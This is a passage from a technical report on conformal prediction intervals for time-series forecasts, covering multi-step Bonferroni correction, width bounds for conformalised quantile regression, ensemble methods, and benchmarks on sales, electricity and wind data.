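When each horizon has 90% coverage, the whole path can stay inside its intervals much less than 90% of the time. For a power station that must run all day, the worst hour matters, and a 24-hour forecast has 24 chances to miss. If misses at different hours were independent, all 24 outcomes would fall inside their intervals on only about 8% of days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted miss rate by the number of steps H. Each step then gets an interval at level 1 − α/H, and the chance of a miss anywhere is at most the sum of the H separate chances, which is α. For a 90% path and normal errors, this has the following cost:

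| Steps | Path coverage with plain 90% intervals and independent misses | Level needed at each step | Extra width | Calibration scores needed per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 48% | 98.6% | 49% | 69 |
| 12 | 28% | 99.2% | 60% | 119 |
| 24 | 8% | 99.6% | 74% | 239 |

Constant-width intervals can widen much more than adaptive ones when they must cover a whole path. In the running example, the constant rule must widen from ±2.82 to ±8.15 for a 12-step path, almost a threefold increase, because the rare misses all come from volatile days. Intervals that follow the regime widen by only 60%. Adaptive width therefore helps more for paths than for single steps, provided the model can estimate quantiles so far out in the tails.

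If the misses are independent, the correction makes the intervals barely wider than they need to be. It makes them much too wide when errors move together, as they do when a forecast is too low for the whole day. In the extreme case where either all 24 steps miss or none do, plain 90% intervals already cover the whole path 90% of the time, and the corrected ones cover it 99.6% of the time. A forecaster can avoid some of the extra width by giving each past day a single score, its worst miss relative to the usual size of errors at that hour, and calibrating on those daily scores.

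Sabashvili applies the Bonferroni correction to sales series. One group of series supplies the calibration errors for the others, so the series must be exchangeable with each other, but the months within a series need not be. The method suits a retailer with thousands of similar shops but is no use to a forecaster with a single series.

### How close the width gets to the oracle's

None of this establishes that CQR's intervals are as short as they could be. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, bound the gap between CQR's width and the oracle's. Let E be the largest error in either estimated quantile at any input. Let S be the calibration error, meaning the threshold that the same calibration data would give if the model knew the true quantiles. Then at every input

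|CQR width − oracle width| ≤ 4E + 2|S|

The proof uses the fact that CQR's width is the raw width plus 2q, where q is the threshold. Each end of the raw interval is off by at most E, so the raw width is off by at most 2E. Moving the ends by at most E also changes each calibration score by at most E. The k-th smallest score therefore changes by at most E, so q lies between S − E and S + E. This means 2q is at most 2E + 2|S| in size, and adding the 2E error in the raw width gives the bound.

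With the true quantiles, 90% of the scores are below zero, so S is a finite-sample estimate of zero. The inequality follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any data set, even when the cases are dependent.

The bound is a worst case and is often loose. In the running example, the model whose half-widths are 1.2 standard deviations has its largest error on volatile days, 6.58 − 4.8 = 1.78, so with unlimited calibration data the bound is 7.1. The real gap is at most 2.5, because CQR's interval on volatile days is 10.7 wide and the oracle's is 13.2. For the model that is 0.445 too short at each end on every day, the bound is 1.8 and the real gap is zero. The bound also depends on the model's worst input, so a single badly estimated region can make it useless everywhere.

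To turn the inequality into a statement about large samples, Zhai and colleagues need assumptions:

- The series is stationary, and a sequence of independent random shocks generates it.
- The quantile model's largest error, E, shrinks to zero as the training data grow.
- The scores under the true quantiles have no gap and no spike near their 90% quantile.
- Old shocks stop mattering quickly enough. If one past shock is replaced by a fresh draw, the effect on the predicted distribution of the score j steps later must shrink at least as fast as j^(−γ), for some γ above 1/2.

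If the scores also have finite variance, the expected gap in width is at most 4 times the expected value of E plus a term that falls as the number of calibration cases, m, grows. For γ above 1, this term is proportional to 1/√m, the same rate as for independent data. For γ between 1/2 and 1, it is proportional to m^(1/2 − γ), which falls more slowly. At γ = 0.8, halving the term takes about ten times as much data, compared with four times for independent data. Under a further condition on the density of the next score given the past, the same two quantities bound how far coverage can be from 90%.

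The last assumption allows some series for which the switch coefficient gives no useful coverage bound. Suppose each day's value is half of yesterday's plus the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The binary digits of today's value then give every past flip, so the switch coefficient equals one at every lag and Barber and Pananjady's coverage bound is empty. But changing a single flip j days ago moves today's value by only 1/2^j, so the series easily satisfies Zhai and colleagues' condition.

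Zhai and colleagues simulated this coin-flip process alongside independent data, a standard autoregression and a long-memory series, whose correlations fade very slowly. The quantile model had the correct form, and the training and calibration blocks each held 128 to 4,096 cases. Across 1,000 runs for each setting, coverage stayed within about one percentage point of 90%. For all four kinds of data, the error in width fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The theory guarantees only the slower rate for the long-memory series, and they caution that the fast decline may not continue at larger sizes.

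Another simulation tested whether more calibration data can make up for a poorly trained model. The outcome was a constant plus long-memory noise, and the forecast was the average of the training block. Once the calibration block was long enough, the width error stopped falling. It stayed at about 0.056 with 64 training cases and 0.0065 with 1,024, compared with an oracle width of 3.29. These errors are small because errors in the centre of a symmetric distribution hardly affect the width. An error in the estimated spread that varies with the input has a much larger effect.

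They also tested CQR on a real task. The New York grid operator publishes a forecast of electricity demand every morning, and Zhai and colleagues put intervals around its percentage errors. They calibrated each hour of the day separately, with the forecast itself and the time of year as inputs to the quantile model, and recalibrated daily. After fixing the design on data up to 2013, they ran it once on 111,010 hours from January 2014 to August 2026. The table compares CQR with constant-width intervals around the median error:

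| Training and calibration days, each | CQR mean width | Constant-width mean width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 365 | 6.01% | 5.86% |
| 730 | 5.86% | 5.81% |
| 1,461 | 5.96% | 5.90% |

Widths are percentages of forecast demand, and coverage was between 88.6% and 89.9% in every case. At 730 days, both methods covered 89.5%. A constant-width interval set in hindsight from all the errors in the test period would have been 5.91% wide, so not knowing those errors in advance added little width. CQR did not reduce the average width, apparently because the forecast and the season were of little use for predicting how uncertain each day was. Using one, two or four years of data also made little difference.

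Coverage was less steady from year to year, going from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019 for the constant-width intervals. The theorem applies to a single split of a stationary series, so it gives no guarantee for a procedure that refits daily or for a series that drifts.

### EnbPI, SPCI and EnCQR

When a series is short, holding back years of data for calibration leaves little for training. Ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI), which Chen Xu and Yao Xie proposed in 2021, need no separate calibration set. The method trains many models on random resamples of the data. For each past case, it averages only the models that did not train on that case and records the error of the average. These errors serve as scores, and a sliding window replaces old errors with new ones as outcomes arrive. Coverage approaches the target for long series if the errors are stationary, the dependence between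 them fades as they get further apart in time, and the model is reasonably accurate. In the basic version, interval width does not depend on the input, so it adapts to volatility only through the sliding window.

Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) fits a model that predicts quantiles of the next error from recent errors, then adds them to the point forecast. In the running example, a few large errors in a row would signal a volatile spell and widen the next interval. SPCI also divides the 10% of misses between the two tails to make the interval as narrow as possible, which can shorten intervals when errors are skewed. But the narrowest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too narrow, and unlike CQR, the usual form of SPCI has no held-out step to correct this.

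EnCQR (ensemble conformalised quantile regression) combines EnbPI's ensemble with CQR's score. Models trained on different parts of the series each predict a lower and an upper quantile. For each past case, the method averages the quantiles from the models that did not train on it and computes the CQR score from that average. The interval's width can therefore vary with the input, and the method uses all the data. Besher and colleagues list it among the CQR methods for energy forecasting, citing Jensen and colleagues (2024).

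Manokhin observed 89% coverage for EnbPI and 85% for SPCI on strongly autocorrelated errors, against a 90% target. Results on real prices were better. *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) tested intervals for Irish day-ahead prices with an 80% target. Plain quantile regression fell short of the target with every forecasting model, while EnbPI and SPCI came closer or reached it. The interval scores of EnbPI and SPCI differed little from each other or from those of combinations with quantile regression. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* reports average scores on Irish day-ahead prices of 38.43 and 38.55 for the two best conformal methods, and 38.37 for an average of conformal and quantile-regression intervals.

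### A benchmark on monthly sales

Sabashvili's 2026 benchmark covers more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries, including fashion, restaurants and electronics. Every method puts 90% intervals around forecasts for the next 12 months from an automatically chosen ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. The benchmark tests ways of calibrating a point forecast and does not include CQR.

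Split conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each horizon reached the 90% target. So did ACI, the ARIMA model's own formula, a multi-step controller and the Bonferroni method for whole paths. Sabashvili judged the Bonferroni method by path coverage. EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal intervals built into statsforecast fell short, SPCI by the most.

In the first comparison, interval scores did not differ significantly between horizon-by-horizon calibration, ACI and the ARIMA formula. On a larger set of series, horizon-by-horizon calibration scored best, followed by the formula and then ACI. ACI's lower ranking makes sense for short monthly series, because a few dozen outcomes provide little information for adjusting the intervals. The plain formula's good results also suggest that these series were fairly well behaved.

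Sabashvili kept each package's default settings, and Manokhin's audit found that statsforecast uses only two past errors by default. This software fault probably explains much of statsforecast's poor coverage, so the result is weak evidence against calibration on rolling past errors. EnbPI and SPCI may also perform poorly with ARIMA models, because resampling months at random breaks up the sequence that ARIMA depends on.

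### Wind power and electricity prices

CQR with boosted trees did well in Bruninx and colleagues' test on nine offshore wind farms. They scored each method's whole set of quantiles with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the pinball loss over quantile levels. It reflects both calibration and sharpness, and lower scores are better. CQR averaged 5.7% of a farm's capacity, compared with 5.6% for a tree-based diffusion model, which generates sample outcomes, and 6.0% and 6.3% for two methods that assume normal errors. CQR trained in about 50 seconds, against two minutes for the diffusion model, and was thousands of times faster at prediction.

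The gap to the methods that assume a normal distribution was largest at very low wind speeds. Output there is close to zero and cannot go below it, but a symmetric normal interval includes negative power. All the methods, including CQR, were hardest to calibrate in that range, even though CQR's marginal calibration used a full year of data.

For electricity prices, fitting a constrained quantile regression on the calibration window can work better than a conformal step. Lipiecki and Uniejewski ran 25 neural networks on German prices and fitted quantile regressions to their forecasts over the latest 364 days, with the constraint that a higher point forecast can never lower a predicted quantile. Over a five-year test that included the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, this gave more reliable intervals than constant-width conformal prediction, and sharper forecasts than the other methods.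 The comparison doesn't include CQR, but it shows that a well-constrained quantile model that is refitted often can achieve good coverage on volatile data without a conformal correction.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained models such as Chronos from Amazon and TimesFM from Google learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training, so nearly all of the new data can be used for calibration. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) compares such models with older methods on hourly Texan electricity demand and three collections of shorter series. It uses split conformal prediction with absolute errors and a 90% target. Newer versions have since replaced the models it tested.

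Of the 2,232 hours of demand data, the pretrained models used 512 as context and 1,720 for calibration, while a combination of statistical models had 447 left for calibration. For forecasts one day ahead, Chronos-Bolt covered 91.3% of outcomes with intervals 31% as wide as those around a naive forecast that repeats the last value. For weekly cash withdrawals 12 weeks ahead, TimesFM 2.0 covered 92.5% with intervals 87% as wide as the naive ones. The pretrained models' advantage comes from both smaller forecast errors and more calibration data.

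With 8,760 hours of data, Chronos-Bolt and both versions of TimesFM missed the 90% coverage target at horizons of three days and a week. Achour and colleagues blame the failure of exchangeability. Another likely cause is that they used one threshold for every hour of the forecast, which mixed large errors late in the week with small ones from its first hours. The methods that did reach the target generally had much wider intervals and larger forecast errors. Each result also rests on only 20 test periods, few for a series with strong seasons.

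Several pretrained models can output quantiles directly, a feature Achour and colleagues did not use. A forecaster can apply CQR to those quantiles without retraining the model, as Moradi and colleagues did with solar forecasts from an outside laboratory. The correction needs only the model's past quantile forecasts and the outcomes that followed, and it uses a separate threshold for each horizon.
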